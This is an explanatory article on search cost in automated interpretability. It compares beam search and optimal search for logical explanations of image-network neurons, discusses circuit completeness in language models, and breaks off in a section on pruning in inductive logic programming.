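# Search cost and missed explanations in automated interpretability

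## What it is to search for an explanation of a network, and how one can be missed

Automated interpretability is the use of software to find out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how a network behaves, and nobody can tell how it works just by reading them. Researchers therefore propose explanations and test them, and they increasingly use programs to do both. Such a program generates candidate explanations, scores them and reports the one with the best score. There are usually far more candidates than any computer can test, so the programs take shortcuts that can miss the best explanation.

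### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

The smallest part of a network that people usually try to explain is the neuron, which combines the numbers it receives from earlier parts of the network into one number, its activation. A neuron fires when its activation is high. In many image networks, each neuron has an activation for every position in the picture, so we can ask where in a picture it fires as well as which pictures make it fire. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined 128 neurons in a scene-classification network and judged that 31% of them fired for at least some unrelated things. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such neurons polysemantic. They describe a shift towards "features", which are directions or other shapes in the space of a whole layer's activations that each correspond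 to a recognisable concept.

Language models, nearly all of them transformers, also have neurons, in blocks called MLPs. They have attention heads as well, which carry information from one position in the text to another. At each word, a head computes a weight for that word and every earlier one, then copies over a mixture of the information at those positions, mostly from those with the largest weights. Heads and MLPs all add their results to one running total, the residual stream, so researchers can consider each part's contribution separately.

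To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers ablate it (or "knock it out"): they replace its activation with something uninformative, run the network again and look at what changes. The results depend on the replacement. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that have the same structure but mention three unrelated names, which removes information about the original names while preserving the grammar. Another option is patching, which uses the activation from a run on a different input.

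They ended up with a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network (some of its parts and the connections between them) that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour. Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy out the remaining name. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The closer the output stays to that of the whole network, the more faithful the circuit is.

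### The four parts of an explainer

Suppose a neuron in an image network fires on white cats and white cars. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives "(cat OR car) AND white" as an example of the kind of formula that could describe it. A program needs four things to find such a formula.

The program needs a language for expressing hypotheses, which are candidate explanations. The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses that the language can express. Mu and Andreas took about 1,100 concepts, such as "water" and "blue", and let their program join them with AND, OR and NOT up to a maximum length. Such limits on vocabulary, operators and length make up the language bias. The program also needs images in which people have marked which pixels show which concept, and a score that measures how well a formula matches the neuron on those images.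 Finally, it needs a search procedure to decide which formulas to try. With 1,198 concepts, three connectives and at most three concepts to a formula, La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule gives about 15 billion formulas, and scoring each one means comparing it with the neuron across the whole dataset. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which builds formulas up one concept at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the best at each step.

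Their score is intersection over union (IoU). It first treats the neuron as either firing or not firing at each pixel, counting it as firing where its activation is in its highest 0.5%. Here are ten invented locations, each a spot in some image.

| Location | What is there | cat | car | white | (cat OR car) AND white | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
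| 2 | white cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | white car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | white car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | white car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | snow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | snow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | black cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | red car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | brown dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let N be the set of locations where the neuron fires and F the set where the formula holds. Then IoU = |N ∩ F| / |N ∪ F|. The neuron fires and the formula holds at locations 1 to 4, so |N ∩ F| = 4. At least one is true at locations 1 to 5 and at 10, so |N ∪ F| = 6. The IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. Locations 6 to 9, where neither is true, are deliberately left out. A real neuron under the 0.5% rule is silent at 99.5% of pixels, so a formula that never held would agree with it at all of those pixels.

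Other explainers have the same four parts. In circuit discovery, the hypotheses are subgraphs, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone can be included or left out in 2^144 ways, more than 10^43. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as the distance between the circuit's output and the whole network's, subject to a limit on the circuit's size. The data are pairs of prompts, an ordinary one and an altered one that supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. Some search procedures remove connections one at a time, while others estimate the importance of all connections at once or train a mask over them.

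When the hypotheses are sentences, a language model usually proposes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a scoring method from 2023 in which a language model predicts a neuron's activations from the proposed sentence. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HYVE that observes a part of a known circuit, writes a hypothesis about it, tests the hypothesis by intervening on the network, and repeats these steps.

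*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) states the common core more abstractly, treating interpretability as a constrained optimisation problem over how faithful an explanation is to the network and how complex it is. This defines what counts as a good explanation but not how to find one.

### Four ways to miss the right explanation

Suppose "(cat OR car) AND white" correctly describes the neuron, but the program reports something else. The cause can be the language, the search, the scoring or a tie, and more computing time reliably fixes only a fault in the search.

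The language may be unable to express the formula. If nobody has marked the cars, the best formula available for the ten locations is "white", with an IoU of 0.50, however long the program runs. One of Mu and Andreas's neurons seems to fire on vertical rails, but the dataset has no annotation for vertical rails, and the program returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The rules for combining concepts can also exclude a formula. La Rosa and Gilpin, like others before them, let each concept appear once and build formulas strictly from left to right, so "(white AND cat) OR (black AND car)" lies outside their space even when all four words are in the vocabulary. The choice of parts limits circuit analysis in the same way. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that an analysis that considers only attention heads will miss whatever the MLPs do.

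The remedy is a richer language. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replace human annotation with a segmentation model that marks any concept the user lists, so someone who suspects that a neuron responds to rails can add "rails". But each addition enlarges the space that the program has to search, and the user still has to think of the word. Barez and colleagues warn that networks may also represent things for which people have no words.

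Maximum formula length is a special case because people keep formulas short partly to save time, so more computing helps indirectly by allowing longer ones. When limited to one concept, Mu and Andreas's program labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten, and the longer formulas showed that the neuron fires on sports fields in general, except football fields. Most neurons are still explained much less well than the toy example. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and gains tailed off after that. Mu and Andreas list noise and concepts missing from the dataset among the possible reasons, but cannot say how much each contributes.

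A search can also miss a formula that the language contains. For example, a greedy search could build formulas from left to right for the same ten locations, using only the concepts "cat", "car" and "white". It takes the step that scores best each time and never goes back. On its own "white" scores 0.50, "cat" 0.33 and "car" 0.29, so the search starts from "white". Joining either of the other two to it with AND, OR or AND NOT gives at most 0.44, so the search stops and returns "white". The better formula begins with "cat OR car", which the search can't reach after starting from "white". Keeping two candidates at each step instead of one is enough to find it. "Cat" is then kept at the first step, "cat OR car" scores 0.50 at the second, and adding "AND white" raises the score to 0.67.

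More computing time solves the problem in this case. In the limit, the search is optimal, which means it is certain to return the best-scoring hypothesis in the space. Some non-optimal searches have blind spots, which are classes of mechanisms that they systematically miss, so running the same search again does not help.

A program can also try the right explanation and reject it because the data or the score ranks it too low. Suppose the annotator forgot to mark the cars at locations 3 and 4. The true formula drops to 2/6, or 0.33, and "white" beats it with 0.50. A poor score can lead to a similar mistake even with perfect data. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of the firing pictures that a description covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share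 of the described pictures on which the neuron fires, is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". A common check on an explanation is to show people the inputs that make a neuron fire most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring only recall. Of the 18 scores they tested, only five, including IoU, passed two simple tests for telling a correct description from one that is too narrow or too broad.

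A circuit can be missed in a subtler way. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models of three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels for sentences from a few examples in the prompt. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label that follows it. No single head carries more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together carry 64 to 92%. A score based on ablating heads one at a time would presumably rate each as nearly irrelevant.

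Searching for longer can't fix a bad score or bad labels, and it may lead to a worse explanation. Among billions of formulas, some will fit a small dataset by chance, which is a good reason to follow Oikarinen and colleagues' advice and evaluate an explanation on data that wasn't used to find it.

The remaining possibility is a tie. Without the two snow locations in the table, "white" holds at exactly the same places as "(cat OR car) AND white". Both score 0.67, and which one the program prints may depend only on the order in which it tried them. With more time, a program can list every explanation that ties for first place, but it needs more data, such as a picture of snow, to choose between them. Ties matter more between explanations of whole mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two published explanations of the same model that both looked valid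 but contradict each other.

### Three meanings of "incomplete"

Researchers in the neighbouring fields that study such searches all use the word "incomplete", and they do not mean the same thing by it.

A search is complete if it is guaranteed to return a solution whenever the hypothesis space contains one. The greedy search above is incomplete because it fails to find a formula with an IoU above 0.6, although one exists.

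In inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples, completeness is a property of the rule. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives an example with four people. Alice is happy, and Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. The rule "estate agents are happy" is incomplete because it doesn't cover Alice, the only positive example. "Lego builders are happy" is complete but inconsistent because it also covers Bob. "Lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" is complete and consistent. A complete search may well try thousands of incomplete rules before finding a complete one.

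A circuit is complete if it contains every part that contributes to the behaviour, including backups. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three main heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated those heads, other heads that normally do not do this took over. A circuit without these backups can be faithful but still leave out part of how the network does the task. Wang and colleagues devised a demanding test for completeness, in which they ablate the same set of parts in the circuit and in the whole network. The two should still behave alike, whichever set is chosen. Their own circuit did much better than a naive one but still failed the hardest versions of this test. Chen and colleagues use a check that needs less computation. They remove the circuit from the network and measure how far performance falls. If the network can still do the task, the circuit is incomplete.

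These meanings can conflict. Suppose a network has two identical routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. Chen and colleagues show that if the score counts only faithfulness and small size, the highest-scoring circuit includes just one route, because the other adds size without improving accuracy. An exhaustive search, which is complete and optimal, would therefore always return an incomplete circuit. Improving the search would not fix this, because the score itself favors the incomplete circuit.

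From here on, we use "complete" and "incomplete" on their own only for searches. We say that a logical rule "covers" or "fails to cover" its positive examples, and for circuits we always use the full term "circuit completeness".

### Methods that test an algorithm someone has written down

Some methods hardly search among explanations at all. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts bottom-up methods, which start from data, with top-down ones, many of which grew out of a theory known as causal abstraction. In a top-down method a researcher first writes down an algorithm as a small causal diagram. The method then looks for parts of the network that could play the role of each step, patches in their activations from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. (In inductive logic programming "top-down" has an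 unrelated meaning, a search that starts from an overly general rule and narrows it.)

The hypothesis space of such a method contains only the one or few algorithms that somebody thought of. Searching it therefore takes little effort, and a good match is real evidence, though Davies and Khakzar note that it does not rule out other subgraphs with a similar effect. After a poor match, researchers still know little about what the network does instead, and the method cannot find an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Probing has the same weakness. It trains a small classifier to detect some property, such as part of speech, in a network's activations, so it can find only the properties that somebody decided to look for.

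Davies and Khakzar went further in 2024, writing that, to their knowledge, every circuit found in a real language model had required a full description of the algorithm in advance. That claim looks too strong. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues give for the "Mary" task has three steps: find the names, drop the repeated one, and output the other. It doesn't include backup heads or the heads that push the output away from the correct name. Wang and colleagues found both by working backwards from the network's output and measuring each head's effect on it, whether or not the algorithm included that head.

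## Beam search over logical descriptions of neurons

### From one concept to a formula

Mu and Andreas's formulas extend an earlier method that gave each neuron a single concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five image collections into Broden, a dataset with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. Their program computed the IoU between a neuron and each of 1,197 concepts and named the neuron after the concept that scored highest. If that IoU was above 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector for the concept. A computer can easily try all 1,197 candidates, so this search is exhaustive and always returns the best concept in the vocabulary.

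Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They rotated the activations in one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, so that each new "neuron" was a random mixture of all the old ones. A rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts therefore match individual neurons much better than they match arbitrary mixtures. Among the neurons that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. They accepted only 37% of the program's labels in the first layer, which Bau and colleagues attributed to a shortage of colour and texture concepts in Broden.

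One concept is often too coarse to distinguish neurons. In the layer of 512 neurons that Mu and Andreas studied, the single-concept method labelled 15 different neurons "pool table" and another 12 "house". Only 42% of the labels belonged to just one neuron, compared with 97% when each formula could use up to three concepts.

Formulas make the search much harder. For m concepts, o connectives and at most n concepts per formula, La Rosa and Gilpin count the candidates as

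Σ o^(k−1) · m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to n.

The product is the number of ways to pick k different concepts in order, and o^(k−1) is the number of ways to put connectives between them. They take 1,198 concepts from Broden, use the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, and stop at three concepts:

| Concepts in the formula | Calculation | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,198 | 1,198 |
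| 2 | 3 × 1,198 × 1,197 | 4,302,018 |
| 3 | 9 × 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196 | 15,435,640,584 |

There are about 1.5 × 10^10 formulas with three concepts. This count treats "cat OR car" and "car OR cat" as different formulas. Only about 6.6 billion are logically distinct, but that is still far too many to test. Each additional concept multiplies the total by about 3,600. Mu and Andreas used formulas of up to ten concepts for most of their analysis, which gives about 10^35 possible formulas.

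They therefore used beam search with a width of 10. At each step, the program joins the ten best formulas so far to every other concept with every connective, and keeps the ten best results. La Rosa and Gilpin use a width of 5 and a maximum of three concepts, so their search scores about 54,000 formulas per neuron, or one in every 290,000 possible formulas. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a related method, INVERT, which also fixes the length of its formulas in advance because testing them all is infeasible.

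### How a beam loses the best formula

Suppose a neuron fires at locations 1 to 4, and the vocabulary has three concepts.

| Concept | Where it holds | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| B | 1 to 4 and 9 to 12 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| C | 1 to 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

"A AND B" holds at exactly locations 1 to 4, so its IoU is 1, but a beam of width 1 never finds it. The beam keeps only C, which has the best score, and then tries to extend it. "C AND A" and "C AND B" still hold only at locations 1 to 3 and score 0.75. "C OR A" and "C OR B" add four unwanted locations and score 0.50. "C AND NOT A" and "C AND NOT B" hold nowhere. With a third concept, "(C OR A) AND B" would also score 1, but the search has already dropped "C OR A". It returns C or an equivalent formula, with an IoU of 0.75.

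A beam of width 2 keeps C and either A or B, which tie for second place. At the next step, the search tries joining the one it kept with the other and finds "A AND B".

The wider beam also fails if the vocabulary contains more decoys. These could be concepts that each hold at locations 1, 2 and 3 and at one other location, which is 13 for the first, 14 for the second, and so on. Each scores 3/5, or 0.60. Together, C and w − 1 of these decoys fill a beam of width w and leave no room for A or B. The program can then recover location 4 only by using OR with A or B, which adds at least four unwanted locations. The result scores at most 0.50, so the decoys displace it again. For any fixed width, therefore, some vocabulary will make the search fail. A real vocabulary of 1,198 concepts contains many near-duplicates, such as "bed", "bedroom" and "pillow", that could fill a beam of five or ten in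 this way.

### A faster search of the same beam

The first improvement to this search made it faster without changing what it finds. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, introduced MMESH, which estimates a formula's IoU before the search computes it. The estimate uses the size of each concept's area in each image, rectangles drawn inside and around that area, and the area's overlap with the neuron. It assumes the most favourable arrangement of the areas that these measurements allow. For example, "table AND white" can't overlap the neuron at more pixels than either "table" or "white" does alone.

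Such an estimate may be too high but is never too low, a property known as admissibility. The program can therefore compute exact scores in order of the estimates, highest first, and stop when the next estimate is too low for the beam. On 100 neurons, this cut the average number of formulas scored exactly from 39,656 to 129. The time per neuron fell from over an hour to under two minutes.

The guarantee covers only formulas that the beam can reach. With a width of 1, MMESH would also return C in the toy example, but sooner.

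### Searching the whole space without scoring all of it

MMESH computes an upper bound on the score of a single formula. La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal algorithm also bounds the scores of all longer formulas that start with it, so it can rule out millions of candidates at once.

The algorithm first classifies each location in the dataset as unique if exactly one concept applies to it, or common if several do. For each concept, it then counts the overlap (places where the concept holds and the neuron fires) and the extras (places where the concept holds and the neuron doesn't fire), separately for unique and common locations. In the toy example, locations 1 to 4 are common and the rest are unique.

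| Concept | Unique overlap | Common overlap | Unique extras | Common extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The IoU is the total overlap divided by the sum of the total extras and the number of places where the neuron fires. For A, that is 4/(4 + 4), as before.

The split helps because two concepts never share a unique location, so the program can compute exactly how each connective changes the unique counts. OR adds them, AND reduces them to zero, and AND NOT leaves the left-hand side's counts unchanged. For common locations the program can compute only a range, because it has counted them without checking which ones coincide. Let a and b be the common overlaps of the left-hand and right-hand sides, and c the number of common locations where the neuron fires.

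| Connective | Smallest possible common overlap | Largest possible common overlap |
|---|---|---|
| OR | max(a, b) | min(a + b, c) |
| AND | max(a + b − c, 0) | min(a, b) |
| AND NOT | max(a − b, 0) | min(a, c − b) |

The same rules work for common extras if c is the number of common locations where the neuron is silent.

For "A AND B", the unique extras disappear, and the common overlap is at least 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 and at most 4. There are no common extras, so the IoU must be 4/4 = 1. The program can calculate this without comparing A and B location by location. With real data, the two limits usually differ.

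The program next bounds the IoU of longer formulas that start from C. Extending C with only AND and AND NOT can't add locations, so the result overlaps the neuron at no more than three locations and its IoU can't exceed 3/4. OR might add the missing fourth location. The counts can't rule out a concept that adds only that location, so formulas that extend C with OR have an upper bound of 1. In general, if a formula has room for t more concepts, the program assumes that OR could add the t largest overlaps that any concepts have in each image.

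The search then runs as follows.

1. Compute an upper and a lower bound on the best IoU reachable from each single concept. There are separate bounds for stopping there, for continuing with just one of the connectives, and for mixing them.
2. Put all these options in a queue, with the highest upper bound first. The highest lower bound anywhere in the queue becomes the threshold. Drop every option whose upper bound is below the threshold.
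3. Take the option at the front. If its formula can still grow, join it to every other concept with every connective, compute bounds for the results and add them to the queue. If it is a finished formula, compute its exact IoU.
4. Whenever a higher lower bound turns up, raise the threshold and prune the queue again. Stop when the queue is empty.

The program has two ways to compute each bound. The quick one uses totals for the whole dataset, and the slower one works image by image. Suppose "table" overlaps the neuron at ten pixels in one image and "white" overlaps it at ten pixels in another. The totals give a bound of ten pixels for "table AND white", while the image-by-image bound is zero. The program uses the quick bound to decide what enters the queue and computes the slower one only for options that reach the front. When it scores a finished formula, it also uses the exact counts to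 correct the bounds of other formulas that share a part with it, typically 2,000 to 3,000 per neuron.

The result must be optimal. If F is the best formula and s is its score, every beginning of F has an upper bound of at least s, because the bound covers F. The threshold never rises above s, because it is a score that some formula is sure to reach. So the program never prunes a beginning of F for falling below the threshold, and it doesn't stop while one is waiting in the queue. It eventually reaches F or another formula with the same score. Programs that learn logical rules can also discard candidates safely, though by a different kind of argument.

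### What the guarantee costs

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the algorithm on three networks trained to recognise scenes: ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-161. They took 50 random neurons from a late layer of each, kept the usual 0.5% cut-off for firing, and allowed three concepts per formula. They used three datasets. Cityscapes has only 25 concepts, and the extended ADE20K has 847, but in both of them no two concepts share a pixel. In Broden, concepts overlap all the time, since the same pixel can be part of a leg, a cat and something black. These are the average times for ResNet-18, in seconds per neuron:

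| Dataset | Concepts | Optimal search | Plain beam | Beam with MMESH | Beam with the new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | 0.08 | 2.77 | 10.37 | 0.17 |
| ADE20K | 847 | 91 | 450 | 38 | 12 |
| Broden | 1,198 | 5,768 | 5,929 | 102 | 123 |

On Broden, the optimal search computed an exact IoU for only 47 formulas per neuron. Nearly all of its computation went to estimating bounds, which it did about 128 million times.

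La Rosa and Gilpin correctly stress that search with the guarantee takes about as long as plain beam search. On Broden it was slightly faster for ResNet-18, 4% slower for AlexNet and 17% slower for DenseNet-161. But someone who needed speed would use MMESH, and search with the guarantee takes 56 times as long as that. At these rates, a layer of 512 neurons would take about 34 days on one graphics card, against 15 hours with MMESH. That is practical for a layer someone cares about, though probably not for routine use on every layer of a network.

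### How often beam search misses, and what it misses

Once La Rosa and Gilpin had the optimal formulas, they could check how often beam search had found them. They give figures for Broden, where concepts overlap. If no two concepts share a pixel, AND matches no pixels and AND NOT changes nothing, so a program can only make mistakes in choosing which concepts to join with OR. Their slides for the ICML 2026 conference add a fourth network, EfficientViT.

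| Network | Beam formula "not optimal" | Of these: different concepts, lower IoU | Same concepts, lower IoU | Same IoU, connected differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% |

The headline figures count the ties in the last column as non-optimal. That seems wrong, because if two formulas have the same IoU, beam search hasn't missed a better score. Without ties, the shares fall to about 7% for ResNet-18, 23% for AlexNet, 28% for DenseNet-161 and 24% for EfficientViT, which is still a lot of neurons. The result also doesn't depend on the 0.5% cut-off. When La Rosa and Gilpin used a broader band of high activations for 50 DenseNet neurons, 33% of the beam formulas differed from the optimal ones, and only 6% of those were ties.

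La Rosa and Gilpin note that the misses often involve AND and AND NOT. Their examples suggest that beam search often misses formulas of the form "(X OR Y) AND Z". For each of the three original networks, they print the beam and optimal formulas for the first nine neurons on which the searches disagreed, 27 pairs in all. The optimal formula has this form in 11 of the pairs, as in "(black OR blue) AND floor" or "(table OR chair) AND dining room", while none of the beam formulas does.

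As in the toy example, two broad concepts are useful here only in combination. To build "(black OR blue) AND floor" from left to right, the search must pass through "black OR blue". Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour labels, so two colours cover about 18% of pixels on average, while the neuron fires at 0.5% of them. Even if the neuron fired only at black and blue pixels, the IoU of "black OR blue" would be about 0.03 at most, and it is probably much lower, so narrower pairs push it out of the beam. If the search starts from "floor" instead, "floor AND black" may score well, but adding the blue floors would require using "floor" again, which the rules don't allow. For this DenseNet neuron, beam search settled on "(floor AND black) OR swimming pool".

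Beam search seems to systematically miss explanations of this form, and a somewhat wider beam may not fix this. But the 27 pairs are all cases where the searches disagreed, so we can't use them to estimate how many neurons in a network have such explanations.

### What a small gain in IoU is worth

Optimal search raises IoU only slightly. For the ResNet-18 neurons on which the two searches differ, the average IoU is 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with optimal search. The average rises from 0.046 to 0.049 for AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 for DenseNet-161. Since the searches differ on only 9% of the ResNet-18 neurons, the average over the whole layer would rise by less than 0.001. In a similar set-up, La Rosa and colleagues found that going from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, which is tens of times more than the layer-wide gain from optimal search.

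Both kinds of search also leave most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. La Rosa and colleagues found that, on average, a three-concept formula from beam search covers 15% of the pixels where the neuron fires, and the neuron fires at 18% of the pixels the formula covers. A gain of 0.004 barely changes this. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Network Dissection on similar grounds, because the best matches that Bau and colleagues display have an IoU of at most 0.30, and they set the threshold for a detector at 0.04 without saying why. Bau and colleagues do report that changing the threshold affects how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The DenseNet-161 averages are close to this threshold, so many of the disagreements for that network probably concern neurons that neither search explains.

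A high IoU can also be misleading. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands by strength and searched for a formula for each band. The lowest band had the best average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest. But 93% of its formulas were default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the same search also returns for untrained networks. Low activations cover so much of each picture that any broad description will overlap with them. Comparing IoU makes much more sense between two formulas for the same neuron and band than between formulas for different neurons or bands.

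Even so, a small gain in IoU can come with a very different description. These are some of La Rosa and Gilpin's pairs:

| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Optimal search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no. 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
| ResNet-18, no. 41 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
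| AlexNet, no. 21 | (road AND street) AND NOT white | 0.0281 | (waiting room OR poolroom) AND floor | 0.0313 |

For neuron 56, the optimal formula is clearly more useful. It describes dining furniture, and the lamps turn out to be misleading. For neuron 21, the description changes from streets to indoor floors, but both formulas fit too poorly to trust. Neuron 41 is the most difficult case, because "pink mountain" replaces "rubble" and "meat" on an IoU difference of 0.0004, measured on the same images that the program searched. A few corrections to the annotations might reverse the order. The optimal formula is certain to have the highest IoU on this dataset, but with a margin that small, the other could plausibly do better on new images.

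La Rosa and Gilpin give an example in which the optimal search changes the meaning of a neuron's explanation without raising its IoU. Beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". A reader of the beam search formula would conclude that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but the dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms to test this exception. It does have flowers in dining rooms, and the optimal formula applies the exception only to flowers. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the optimal search identifies the correct alignment and that beam search can't reverse its early decisions.

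The beam formula is misleading, as the paper argues, but its conclusion goes further than the data. The two formulas disagree only about a ball pit in a dining room, where the beam formula predicts that the neuron stays silent and the optimal formula predicts that it fires. The dataset has no picture of such a scene, and one would be needed to settle the matter. The optimal formula describes the data more naturally, since it doesn't mention an exception that nobody has observed. But both formulas have the same score, so a search that guarantees the best score could have returned either one.

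Making such pictures is often feasible. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" that made their network more likely to answer "swimming hole". When they edited a picture to make the water blue, their network and several others changed their answer to "grotto". A short clause such as "AND NOT blue" can therefore be enough to predict a mistake, even when it adds little to the IoU. Testing whether neuron 56 responds to lamps outside dining rooms would take a similar edit.

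### Where the guarantee stops

The optimal search finds the best explanation only within its hypothesis space, and La Rosa and Gilpin kept the same narrow space that earlier papers had used. It contains only concepts that a person or a segmentation program has marked in the images. Mu and Andreas warn against taking a missing explanation as proof that a network does not encode a concept or a bias, and their warning applies equally to an exhaustive search. The need for pixel-level annotation also limits the kinds of network that can be studied. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating explanations of neurons, describes Mu and Andreas's method as suited mainly to convolutional neurons, whose activations form a map that can be laid over the image.

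The formulas must also be short. The bounds assume that the most helpful concepts in each image are always available, which is far too optimistic, and La Rosa and Gilpin observe that the search explores the space almost level by level. They used three concepts throughout the main experiments and leave tighter bounds for longer formulas to future research, so the ten-concept formulas on which Mu and Andreas based most of their findings remain unchecked. Their beam search with the new bounds handles longer formulas well, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best formula. On ADE20K with 20 concepts, it took 0.42 minutes per neuron, while MMESH took about 27 minutes.

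The algorithm is slowest on neurons that no formula fits. When the best IoU is below 0.04, thousands of formulas score about equally badly, few of them fall below the threshold, and the queue grows very long. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and reserving the optimal search for neurons that turn out to be interpretable. That seems sensible, but if the only good formula for a neuron is of the kind that beam search misses, the neuron may look uninterpretable and never get the optimal search.

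Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using common words and parts of speech as concepts. Because a sentence contains many words, almost every input falls under several concepts and hardly any locations are unique. The exact counts for unique locations then contribute almost nothing, so the bounds become loose, and La Rosa and Gilpin expect the search to be slower for text. All their timings and error rates are for image networks.

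## Pruning without losing solutions in inductive logic programming

La Rosa and Gilpin's search discards a formula when it can prove that neither the formula nor its extensions will score high enough. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples, can discard hypotheses without losing solutions in another way. Its standard task requires rules that fit every example, so a hypothesis that gets one example wrong can rule out thousands of related hypotheses.

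### Rules that have to fit every example

An ILP program needs positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) uses the task of learning to find the last letter of a word. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in "a" and "penelope" in "e". The negative examples are the false statements that "emma" ends in "m" and "james" in "e". The background knowledge defines the relations that rules may use on a list of letters: its head is the first letter, its tail is the rest, and it is empty if it has no letters.

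A hypothesis is a set of rules. These two together work for words of any length:

1. B is the last letter of A if B is the head of A, C is the tail of A, and C is empty.
2. B is the last letter of A if C is the tail of A and B is the last letter of C.

Rule 2 is recursive, meaning it uses the relation it defines. It removes letters from the front until only one is left, and rule 1 then gives the answer.

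A hypothesis is a solution if it covers every positive example and no negative ones. Cropper and Morel look for the shortest solution, which they call optimal. They count each conclusion and each condition as one unit, so the two rules above have a length of seven. The usual argument for short programs is that they are more likely to be right about new examples.

### How language bias shrinks the space

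A hypothesis can be any subset of the possible rules, so r possible rules give 2^r hypotheses. Cropper and Morel calculate the size of the space when there are limits on the length and number of rules:

r = h · v^a · Σ C(b · v^a, i), summed over i from 1 to m

hypotheses = Σ C(r, j), summed over j from 1 to n

Here *h* is the number of relations allowed in a conclusion and *b* is the number allowed in conditions. Each relation has at most *a* arguments, each rule has at most *v* variables and *m* conditions, and each hypothesis has at most *n* rules. *C*(*x*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *x*.

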